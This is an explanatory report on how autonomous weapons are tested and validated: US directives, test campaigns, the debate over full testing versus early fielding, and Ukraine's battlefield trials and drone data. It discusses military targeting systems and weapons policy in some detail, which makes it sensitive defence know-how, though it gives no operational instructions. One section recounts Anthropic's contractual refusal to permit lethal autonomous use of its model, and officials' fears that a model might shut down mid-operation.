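# Validating autonomous weapons when an adversary may not validate its own

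## What it means to validate an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Before using one, a military has to validate it, which means finding out whether it attacks the targets its operators intend, and nothing else, in the conditions where they will use it. Validation takes time, and an enemy may decide to skip it.

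A small armed drone shows what the work involves. A soldier flies it by radio, watching the picture from its camera. Today's drones depend on a link of this kind, and when jamming, terrain or distance cuts it, most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Suppose the maker has given this drone a computer that takes over when the link goes. Its software searches the camera image for vehicles, picks out one that resembles an enemy truck and steers the drone into it. Nobody watches the last part of the flight. Before a commander lets anyone launch it, someone should have shown that:

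- the software recognizes enemy trucks in the light, weather and terrain of the front, from the angles and distances at which the drone will meet them;
- it leaves alone ambulances, buses, farm vehicles and its own side's trucks;
- the drone stays inside the area and the time limit that the commander set, even if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation too;
- it breaks off when it finds no target or the picture is too poor to tell, since with the link gone it has no way to ask;
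- decoys, netting and false signals do not turn it onto the wrong target, and nobody can tamper with its software;
- the soldiers who launch it know what it will do, and when not to send it;
- all of this still holds after the next software update.

Every item depends on conditions. Software trained to recognize trucks in pictures of summer fields may miss trucks in snow, or detect trucks that aren't there. Testers therefore report their results for an operating envelope, which is the stated set of conditions (place, weather, targets, interference) in which they have shown that the weapon works. The weapon may well work outside the envelope too, but nobody has shown that it does.

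### Terms

The definition of an autonomous weapon given above comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The wording has hardly changed since the first version, which was issued in November 2012 and reported at the time by the Federation of American Scientists. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone with the same airframe, camera and computer can be either type. It is semi-autonomous if the soldier marks one particular truck before the jamming starts and the drone only follows that truck, but autonomous if she sends it to a stretch of road to attack whatever trucks turn up.

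The line is less sharp for groups. An operator may select a particular formation of tanks, but the directive's glossary excludes a whole class of target, or a model of tank, from counting as a "specific target group". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, criticizes the directive for leaving the limits of such a group unclear. That criticism seems wrong about whole classes of target, given the glossary, but it is stronger for a formation that scatters. Suppose a commander launches a swarm of drones at tanks that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks disperse to find cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the single tanks that the swarm then hunts down are still the group the commander chose.

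Whether a weapon is autonomous can also depend on how its users choose to run it. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, according to Just Security, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to make the final decision on each attack. Tests of such a weapon in this semi-autonomous mode would show little about how it behaves when its users let it attack without an operator's approval.

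Verification means checking that a system was built to its specification, while validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions in which they will use it. If the specification calls for a drone to detect an uncovered truck at 300 meters, a drone that does so passes verification. If the enemy has since started to drive with cages and netting over every truck, the same drone fails validation, because the specification no longer describes the trucks it must detect. The directive uses both words throughout without defining either. Arms control writers use "verification" to mean finding out whether another state keeps an agreement, which this report calls compliance checking.

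All this work is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The department's definition also includes civilian damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

### A test campaign, step by step

Directive 3000.09 sets out what an American test campaign must cover. Its Section 3 applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the Defense Department buys them, so rapid purchases are not exempt. The section is barely a page long, and the detailed methods are in other manuals or left to the test offices.

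A campaign starts with written requirements. A tester can check a limit on how often the drone may dive on a civilian vehicle, at given distances and in given light, but not an instruction like "avoid civilian vehicles". The directive asks for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI, and tells the Pentagon's chief AI office to work out what testable means for the parts that do. It also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area consistent with what the commander intended, and if it cannot, to either stop or get further input from an operator. A drone with a jammed radio can only stop, so the break-off function becomes one of the most important things to test.

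Software checks come next, and they are mostly verification. Engineers list the weapon's operating states (for the drone, perhaps transit, search, track, attack and abort) and the permitted moves between them, which the directive calls a state transition matrix. They can then check that the drone never goes straight from transit to attack and that it can reach abort from every other state. Other teams repeatedly attack the software as a hacker would, because the directive makes cyber testing part of verification and validation. The image recognizer is hard to inspect this way because its behavior comes from millions of learned numbers rather than rules an engineer can read, so the team has to run it on pictures that were not used in training and count the mistakes.

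In simulation, the team can test the drone on thousands of roads, in seasons and traffic jams that it could never stage, and repeat rare and dangerous cases, such as a school bus overtaking a military convoy. The directive calls for modeling and simulation "whenever feasible" when software changes. Because the results depend on the accuracy of the model, the team needs to check them against real flights.

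Those flights take place on a range, where engineers fly the actual drone, probably with an inert warhead, against real vehicles and mock-ups with the jammers switched on. The military calls this developmental testing. It is meant to find faults while the designers can still correct them. The directive also requires looking for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning things the complete system does that nobody designed into it. For instance, two drones that each behave well alone might both chase the same truck and leave the area they were supposed to search.

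Operational testing consists of trials by ordinary military users in realistic conditions, including a simulated enemy. Tired soldiers operate the drone from its manual, and the opposing team can hide from it, bait it and jam it. The directive's standard is that weapons function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This is demanding because an opposing team that learns from each flight is harder to beat than a fixed set of targets. The trials test the crew as much as the machine, since under the directive's glossary a failure can result from human error or a confusing control panel as well as from a coding mistake, a decoy or an enemy who got into the supply chain. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the standards for these trials and approves the test plans for major programs.

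The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" and to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but it sets no threshold for either. According to its glossary, "acceptable" does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking anything. Someone therefore has to judge what is acceptable for each weapon. How many trials would support that judgment is a separate statistical question.

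Lawyers separately assess whether the weapon can be used lawfully at all. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges the states that have joined it to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a procedure for this weapons review or require states to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of Pentagon policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Under Directive 3000.09, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

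The legal review relies heavily on the tests. To judge whether soldiers can aim the drone at military vehicles and spare civilian ones, a lawyer needs to know how often and where it confuses the two. Its use may be lawful on an empty desert road but unlawful in a town, which makes the operating envelope a legal boundary as well as a technical one. More generally, Wood and Hamilton point out that the legal review, the policy review and the test reports all draw on the same evidence.

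Retesting continues after approval, and for software it never really ends. After a weapon's first operational trials, the department must keep collecting data from it, and any further change must undergo "appropriate" verification, validation and testing to show that critical safety features still work. A new or revised operating state requires additional tests of that state, while a change to the transitions between states may require the whole system to repeat operational trials. The owners also have to watch for changes outside the weapon, because a new jammer or decoy can invalidate old results even if the code hasn't changed.

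Testers must also confirm that the AI in a weapon can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data, so that its owners can correct bad behavior when they discover it. This requirement is in some tension with the department's demand for tests after each change. How much the two conflict depends largely on what testing the test office considers "appropriate" for a small update, which the directive leaves to the office's discretion.

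### Who approves, and what they can waive

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials both before formal development and before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who look for a sound design and a credible plan for testing. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials then look for evidence that the weapon has performed under realistic conditions, including enemy action, that its operators understand it, that monitoring is in place, and that the legal review is complete.

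The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review, though not from the testing.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review | Section 3 testing |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no intended autonomous mode | No | Yes |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon that defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against objects in sudden or massed attacks | No | Yes |
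| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects | No | Yes |
| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | No | Yes |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, before development and before fielding | Yes |

"Operator-supervised" means that a person can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The jammed drone cannot qualify, because nobody can reach it and because it searches for targets rather than defending anything. In its truck-hunting mode it would need both approvals. A version meant only to follow a truck that the soldier had marked would need neither, which gives a program office in a hurry a reason to describe its weapon as semi-autonomous. The department has some protection against this, since officials must document why a weapon is exempt, and commanders must get approval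 before using an exempt weapon in a way that would have required it.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive contains no measure of "substantially". A working group of Pentagon offices advises programs on request.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials involved in the review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The waiver covers the senior review and its criteria but not Section 3, so on paper a waived weapon still has to go through its tests. However, three people outside the program no longer have to confirm that the tests took place and that the results were good enough. That is a considerable loss, because the testing requirement is easier to bend if nobody checks it when a commander wants the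 weapon next month.

Outsiders can read the standard but cannot tell how many weapons have met it, failed it or received a waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson told the defense news site DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Three years later the department was still saying little, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

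The directive also sets a standard for process. When it was reissued in 2023, an official told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense found a flowchart, the working group and paragraphs of ethical principles in it, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### The update ordered in June 2026

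On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which aims to speed up the adoption of AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews after that. By early December 2026 no updated text was public, and no news report had announced one. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new headquarters for drones and other autonomous systems, due to start work by October 2027, but does not mention the directive. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it; the memorandum did not order publication, and separately called for a classified annex. The latest public version is therefore still the January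 2023 text.

The memorandum directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for that testing, again with no commitment to publish them.

A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked the defense secretary in a letter what safeguards the department would have against friendly fire, civilian harm and enemy manipulation if the revision sped up fielding or compressed the tests. Gallego (2026) worried that a hastily fielded weapon might attack American or allied troops or civilians, and that an adversary might trick one into doing so in the hope that the host country would then close its bases to American forces.

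Congress might write the current rules into law before the Pentagon loosens them. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would codify the 2023 review process, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft also includes testing criteria and would create a database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would make the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds, responsible for ensuring that weapons work against an adaptive enemy.

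Others want the update to widen the rules. The CSIS paper argues that software which assigns targets to many drones at once should itself count as an autonomous weapon, because it increasingly chooses the targets. This would be a large change for testers, since tests that examine only the drones can't find errors in that software. If the software mistook a bus for a troop carrier and sent a drone to strike it, the drone would pass its own test by hitting the bus.

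### The cost in time

Some of the delay in fielding a weapon is paperwork, which a government can cut, but the rest is harder to remove. Wood and Hamilton observe that AI models benefit from retraining on fresh battlefield data, and that the testing a review requires can take longer than the developer needs to produce the next version. Small changes in the training data can shift a model's behavior in ways that are hard to trace, so test results for one version cannot be assumed to hold for the next. Starting the review only when the weapon is ready to deploy makes things worse, because any defect it finds may also be present in every later version already built on that one. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and military advisers inside the companies so that review proceeds alongside development, though they admit that this would not solve the whole problem. It would save some time,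 but the drone would still have to be tested against trucks under netting, in snow and under jamming.

Forces in Ukraine adapt their drones and software within days. If one side tests each version of a weapon properly, the enemy may have changed its camouflage before the results are in. A side that does not test may get its weapon to the front months sooner, but with less evidence that it will hit the right targets.

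There are three main answers to this problem. One is to test weapons fully regardless of what the enemy does, because a weapon that attacks the wrong things harms the side that uses it. Another is to field weapons early, within limits, and use combat to gather evidence that a test range cannot provide. A third is to limit the weapons by agreement, so that no state has to choose between testing and keeping up with its adversaries.

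## The case for full testing whatever the enemy does

On this view, a military should test an autonomous weapon in every condition where it plans to use it, even if the enemy does not test its own. Supporters argue from self-interest, from duties toward civilians, and from the effect that visible care may have on rivals. These arguments are independent, and they do not all support the same amount of testing.

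### Self-interest

A weapon that picks its own targets may attack its owner's troops, much as American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The weapon may also be wasted. If the truck-hunting drone dives on a burnt-out wreck, its side loses the drone without destroying a working truck.

Failures also affect whether soldiers use the weapon. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Mitt Regan and the philosopher Jovana Davidovic want testing to produce "calibrated" trust, meaning that people rely on a weapon only as far as its performance in the given conditions warrants. A commander without test results has little basis for judging how far to trust it. After one near miss she may stop using the drones, or after a few good strikes she may send them somewhere they don't work.

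Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, apply the point to competition with China. They argue that if the United States lowers its safety thresholds to adopt military AI faster, it may end up weaker, with unreliable systems that cause mistakes and give adversaries openings to exploit. As a precedent, they cite the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed methods for setting limits on technological risk during the nuclear arms race. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people. His work shows that a country can set safety limits during an arms race, but nuclear power is an easier case because delaying a power station mostly costs money, whereas delaying a weapon may lead to deaths.

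Self-interest is a strong reason for a force to test its weapons a lot, but not to test them fully whatever the enemy does. Another month of testing serves the force only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and that balance depends on the enemy's behavior. A force about to be overrun might sensibly launch a drone that goes wrong one time in five. Self-interest also gives little protection to civilians on the other side, since a drone that often mistakes buses for trucks but never attacks its own troops could still seem worth using.

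### Duties to civilians

The legal argument fills part of that gap. Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the weapons review rule, requires its parties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions in attack. Article 51 adds that one side's violations do not release the other from these obligations. A state can usually retaliate in kind when a trade partner breaks a tariff agreement, but civilians keep their protection when their army breaks the rules because they have not broken them themselves. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts the duty to distinguish as customary law.

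Some states have kept a limited right to respond in kind. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it reserved the right to take otherwise forbidden measures against an enemy that made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, to make it stop. This right would hardly excuse skipping tests, because an enemy that fields an inadequately tested weapon is not necessarily attacking civilians deliberately, and fielding another such weapon would not make it stop.

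The law is less clear about how much testing it requires. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to verify that their targets are military, and states commonly take this to mean whatever is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A government under invasion could argue that a two-year test campaign is not feasible. But the ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies in an emergency, and a commander cannot comply with it without some idea of how often the drone picks the wrong target. The law therefore seems to require at least enough testing to judge the error rate where the weapon will be used, and that minimum does not depend on what the enemy does.

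Regan and Davidovic move the duty back to peacetime. Just war theory traditionally asks when a state may go to war and how it may fight. They work in a newer branch, *jus ante bellum*, which asks how a state may prepare. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state may keep an army because the army protects people from violent attacks on their basic rights.
2. It must prepare that army in ways that reduce the risk of starting an unjust war or killing unjustly in a just one.
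3. Weapons that use AI raise both risks. They are brittle, meaning that they work badly outside the conditions they were built for, and their operators may not notice when this happens or understand why. In a crisis, a rival may not know whether a machine's attack was intended. In war, mistakes could spread faster than people can step in.
4. The state must therefore test such weapons rigorously, and review whether they can comply with the law, before it deploys them.
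5. It must also develop them in ways that do not push other states into deploying weapons without such tests.

Preparation before a war matters because it affects the choices an army has during it. An army that has only untested drones when fighting starts must either use them or go without. The argument applies to any weapon that uses AI in targeting, including non-autonomous weapons whose software only advises a person.

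This is the most complete defense of the position because nothing in its first four steps depends on how the enemy tests. But the first step also creates a problem. If armies are justified because they protect people, a state that withholds a useful weapon during an invasion may be failing the people it is supposed to protect.

### Giving rivals less reason to rush

The fifth step concerns the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe and prompt them to respond. Regan and Davidovic think AI makes the dilemma worse. Outsiders cannot see the software that a weapon's abilities depend on, and even an accurate estimate of those abilities soon goes out of date. States have little shared experience of such weapons and may believe that whoever attacks first at machine speed will win. A government is then likely to assume the worst and deploy whatever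 it has, so even a carefully tested weapon can lead the other side to deploy untested ones.

They advise governments to stop talking about decisive advantages and an "AI arms race", to commit publicly to testing, and to disclose how their reviews work without revealing the results. Because testing takes money and time, they see the commitment as a "costly signal" to rivals that testing their own weapons would not put them at a disadvantage.

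The argument that full testing reassures rivals is the weakest. A costly signal persuades because a bluffer would not send it, but here a rival mostly sees the promise to test. A planner in Beijing can read Directive 3000.09 but not the test results. Testing also makes weapons work better, which a rival may find more alarming than reassuring. In *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, a longer report on the same argument, Davidovic and Regan acknowledge that shared safety methods could help an adversary field effective weapons sooner. They also caution that Cold War agreements dealt largely with weapons the other side could see.

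### What full testing would involve

Regan and Davidovic describe the range of scenarios a weapon might meet as "immense, if not infinite", and they do not ask a state to test it in every one. They accept some risk of failure as long as the weapon fails without doing much harm. For the drone, that might mean crashing in an empty field.

They want testing to last for the weapon's whole life, from design to retirement. A weapon whose software keeps learning in use may in effect become a new weapon, so the testers have to decide in advance how much change calls for a new test campaign. For smaller changes, the longer report proposes "modular" testing, with clear rules for which tests to repeat after which change. A new camera would require retesting the drone's image recognizer but perhaps not its break-off function. The same recognition software might help one vehicle steer and another choose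 targets, so passing the tests for one job does not qualify it for the other. Programs that feed data to each other need to be tested together, and with operators who have different levels of training.

The rules do not exist yet. Someone has to decide whether the first snowfall or a new kind of netting counts as a new environment, and Davidovic and Regan admit that this is often hard to tell.

Testers would also help define the conditions the weapon is allowed to operate in, and would compare it with the alternatives under those conditions. A target recognizer that does well on open roads may still do worse there than a soldier watching a screen, in which case the army should keep using the soldier.

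An army would then field a weapon gradually, releasing the functions it had already tested and keeping the others switched off. Regan and Davidovic take this idea from a 2021 review by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which compares it to the way hospitals give young doctors more freedom as they gain experience. While some functions were still off, the army could use what the longer report calls shadow testing, where the software records what it would have done but cannot act.

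Soldiers might at first control the drone by radio in every attack, while its computer logs which vehicle it would have chosen. If the computer chose well on summer roads, the army could let it finish attacks on trucks that a soldier had marked, in places without civilian traffic. The drone would hunt for trucks by itself only later, if at all.

### A supplier that refused

In early 2026 Anthropic used the reliability argument against a customer, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department had always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic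 could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

In fall 2025 the department asked for terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a January email that the company's proposals came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave it three days to accept the terms.

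Amodei (2026) publicly refused the Pentagon's request on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. The department wanted the model for "all lawful purposes", but a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, as reported in ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*.

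The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, which lets the department keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. In the supporting memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war and said that the company had demanded an approval role in operations. Anthropic denied wanting such a role. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

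Hegseth made the two designations under different laws, and the courts have so far split on them. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one while the case went on, citing "an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On August 27 the California court struck down the other as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It found that the company had no way to change or shut down a deployed model.

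On September 25 the Washington court upheld Anthropic's designation by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. For now the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

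Neither court had to decide whether Claude could be trusted to choose targets. Amodei's statement gives no error rates and covers only the systems of early 2026. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before use, and Directive 3000.09 applied throughout, so the dispute does not show that the Pentagon meant to skip testing. The two sides disagreed about who decides when the evidence is good enough. Both could also appeal to reliability, because a model that refuses an order during a battle fails the troops too. One supplier's refusal may not keep AI out of weapons, since OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

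### When the weapon arrives too late

The main objection to full testing is that the weapon may arrive too late to protect anyone. Gradual fielding is the best reply, because the army can use the weapon early in a narrow range of conditions and widen that range as evidence comes in.

Armies already use autonomous weapons within narrow limits. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep chasing a selected target after losing their data link, but operators flew them until the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airfields, operators picked the targets on their screens, and the drones could continue without a radio signal. These examples show that limited autonomy can be useful in war, but not that any army has widened the limits because test evidence supported it.

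Some of the data needed for testing can be gathered in war, where the trucks, camouflage and jamming are real. Regan and Davidovic would prefer such data to simulated data when the stakes are high. Shadow testing could collect thousands of examples on ordinary missions without letting the software attack anything.

The drone's most valuable function, completing an attack after jamming cuts its link, produces the least evidence. The drone can no longer report what it saw, and the impact destroys its records. Unless another drone is watching, nobody learns whether it hit a truck or a bus. Shadow tests on flights with a working link help, but those flights probably take place where the jamming is weaker.

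The limits also have to work when soldiers at the front are under pressure. If a drone can already find and attack targets by itself, only a setting or an order stops soldiers from letting it, and a unit that is losing ground has a strong reason to ignore the order. A lock that soldiers cannot change would be more reliable. But a drone that relies on satellite navigation may not detect that it has left its permitted area if the enemy is jamming satellite signals as well.

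Gradual fielding is a reasonably good reply where a person can still check the software's choices, or where there are few civilians to hit, such as at sea or on an emptied stretch of the front. It works badly for a drone that attacks without human supervision near towns. If enemy convoys share a road with buses, the army would have to keep its drones off that road until it had better evidence, and accept that some convoys will get through.

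## The case for fielding early and testing in combat

Supporters of early fielding want to move much of the testing from the range to the front. A force gives a new weapon a short trial, hands it to a few units and sends their complaints back to the maker, who fixes the faults in the next version. Ukraine buys many of its drones this way, and the Trump administration wants the American military to adapt as quickly.

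The argument has four steps:

1. Tests go stale. A range team can only imitate the enemy it knows about. If testing the truck-hunting drone takes a year, the team will have shown that it finds last year's trucks through last year's jamming.
2. Delay costs lives. While the drone sits on a range, the trucks it could have destroyed carry shells to the guns.
3. Combat supplies data that no range can. The enemy at the front hides, jams and deceives as well as it is able to, every day.
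4. Cheap weapons make failure affordable. An army that loses a fighter jet to a software fault may lose the pilot too, whereas an army that loses a small drone launches another.

The first two steps reinforce each other, because an enemy who adapts shortens a weapon's useful life. Suppose one version of the drone saves ten lives a month and, untested, kills four people a month by mistake. A week of trials would cut the mistaken deaths to two a month, and two months of full testing would cut them to one. The table shows the net lives saved between the day that version is ready and the day the enemy's countermeasures make it useless.

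| Version stays useful for | Fielded at once | After a week of trials | After two months of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 18 | 22 | 9 |
| Two years | 144 | 190 | 198 |

With these invented numbers, full testing is the best choice for the long-lived weapon and the worst for the short-lived one. Ukrainian drones are closer to the short-lived weapon. Ukraine's first deputy defense minister, Oleksii Vyskub, says in Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026) that drone makers there often update their products every three months before sending them back into combat.

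But a week of trials gives a better result than none in both rows, so the argument supports short tests rather than no tests. The argument also depends heavily on the figure of four mistaken deaths. If the untested drone killed twelve people a month by mistake, fielding it at once would kill more people than it saved, and an army that hasn't tested its drone cannot tell which of these cases it faces. The calculation also treats a soldier saved and a bystander killed as interchangeable, contrary to the law of war.

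### How Ukraine tests at the front

Brave1 is a state-backed organization that connects arms makers with the soldiers who use their products. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* that it works with Brave1 to write a test method for each class of uncrewed system. Eight manufacturers took part in the trials of FPV (first-person-view) drones, which pilots fly using the drone's camera. They flew the drones up to 25 kilometers and attacked targets on a range under several kinds of jamming. If a drone does well in such near-combat conditions, the ministry starts the contracting process.

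The ministry then gives 80 percent of its drone funding to the systems that are most effective according to battlefield data, and 20 percent to new technologies. The smaller share pays for experiments while limiting how much the army spends on unproven weapons. Manufacturers also run trials with particular units. Roboneers, a Ukrainian company, finished the first combat trials of its BULLDOG drone with the 23rd Mechanized Brigade in November, according to Militarnyi's *ROBONEERS' BULLDOG Drone Completes First Combat Trials with the 23rd Brigade* (2026).

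Brave1 opened the system to foreign companies in July 2025 through its Test in Ukraine scheme. A company can run the trials itself in Ukraine, adjusting its product as it goes, or hand the product to Brave1's specialists and receive a report (United24 Media, *Want to Test Your Drone in Combat*). Companies that stay at home train Ukrainian troops online, according to Reuters' *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister and now the defense minister, promised foreign companies experience that "simply cannot be simulated in a lab" (Desmarais, 2025, *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*).

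Kohanets (2025) reports in *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms* that 45 foreign companies had applied within a month. By May 2026 hundreds had applied, and dozens were testing in Ukraine. In practice the scheme is more cautious than its launch suggested. According to Business Insider, companies first get a permit, then go through trials on a proving ground, then get advice from experienced soldiers, and only some go on to receive data from the front.

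One of the foreign companies was Occam Industries, a British startup that makes AI software for drones. Its software worked in early tests, but the European-made equipment that carried it did not suit the front. Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers, and by May the software was on Ukrainian drones and on its way to the battlefield. Occam said the testing had let it "quickly move from what doesn't work to what does". The company learned from failure, but it seems to have done so before its software reached combat, so its experience supports realistic trials more than testing in combat.

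Companies also have a commercial reason to take part. Buyers will ask whether a product is in use in Ukraine and, "If not, why not?", a British industry association official told Rozouvan in *Ukrainian partnerships grow as strategic advantage for Europe*. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, has urged more companies to test their weapons there. He said the few that tried either learned a lot or went home because they could not compete, but "that is going to be the environment that we face" (*NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine*). Vyskub could think of only one Western company that was ready to match Ukraine's pace.

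Ukraine has begun to put weapons already in use through common tests. In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 ran what they called the first large test of automatic guidance under a single scenario. A drone had to fly two kilometers, lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Seven companies each had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase, according to its report *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

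By then Ukrainian units were already using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to attack targets, so the test was a way to choose which products to buy in bulk. It was a lenient test, because a guidance module that hits half the time has an even chance of passing.

### The data from combat

Ukraine's best evidence for the third step is the 5 million labeled battlefield frames held by Avengers Labs, a defense ministry platform for training AI. Most come from DELTA, the military's combat information system. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the frames show tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones. A private company could hardly build such a collection, and a test-range team could not stage it. New frames keep arriving, so a model can learn to recognize the camouflage in current use.

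RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform* reports that more than 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform and up to 12 British ones are due to join them. Companies train their models inside a secure system and cannot take the data away. When the government opened the data to partners, Fedorov explained that Ukraine must defeat Russia "in every technological cycle", according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*.

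The ministry lists two common uses for the models. In one, an operator marks a target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight, which makes it semi-autonomous. In the other, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic permits an attack without further approval, the weapon is autonomous, much like the truck-hunting drone.

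The case for speed is easiest to accept when the target is a machine in the air. Chomsky reports in *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* that one Brave1 company took an interceptor drone from prototype to combat in less than a year. An operator selects an incoming attack drone and orders the interception, which the interceptor then carries out on its own. Fedorov said that such autonomy allows a faster response to mass attacks on cities. Each month of delay leaves people exposed to attack drones, while a missed interception usually loses the defender a cheap interceptor. The interceptor is unlikely to encounter civilian vehicles such as buses, but a mistake could still be serious if it chased a friendly aircraft.

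### The American version

In Washington, the argument for fielding early starts from what competitors are doing rather than from fighting at a front line. In a June 2026 White House memorandum, President Trump accused earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI. He wrote that competitors had meanwhile fielded their own AI and autonomous systems, "employing them with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He offered no evidence, which leaves open whether the claim is true. Elsewhere in the memorandum, he ordered the intelligence agencies to make foreign AI a priority, including how other states govern it.

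A rival's carelessness about testing is a reason to hurry only if its weapons arrive sooner and are good enough to win battles. Poorly tested weapons may work badly.

Trump wanted "rapid experimentation and validation", and the standard test methods were due by October 3. He also ordered a plan within 90 days for new computing facilities and asked that it include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. The range itself has no deadline.

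On paper, some of the requirements are strict. The memorandum calls for robust AI, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Tests conducted only within those conditions cannot show that a system meets this requirement.

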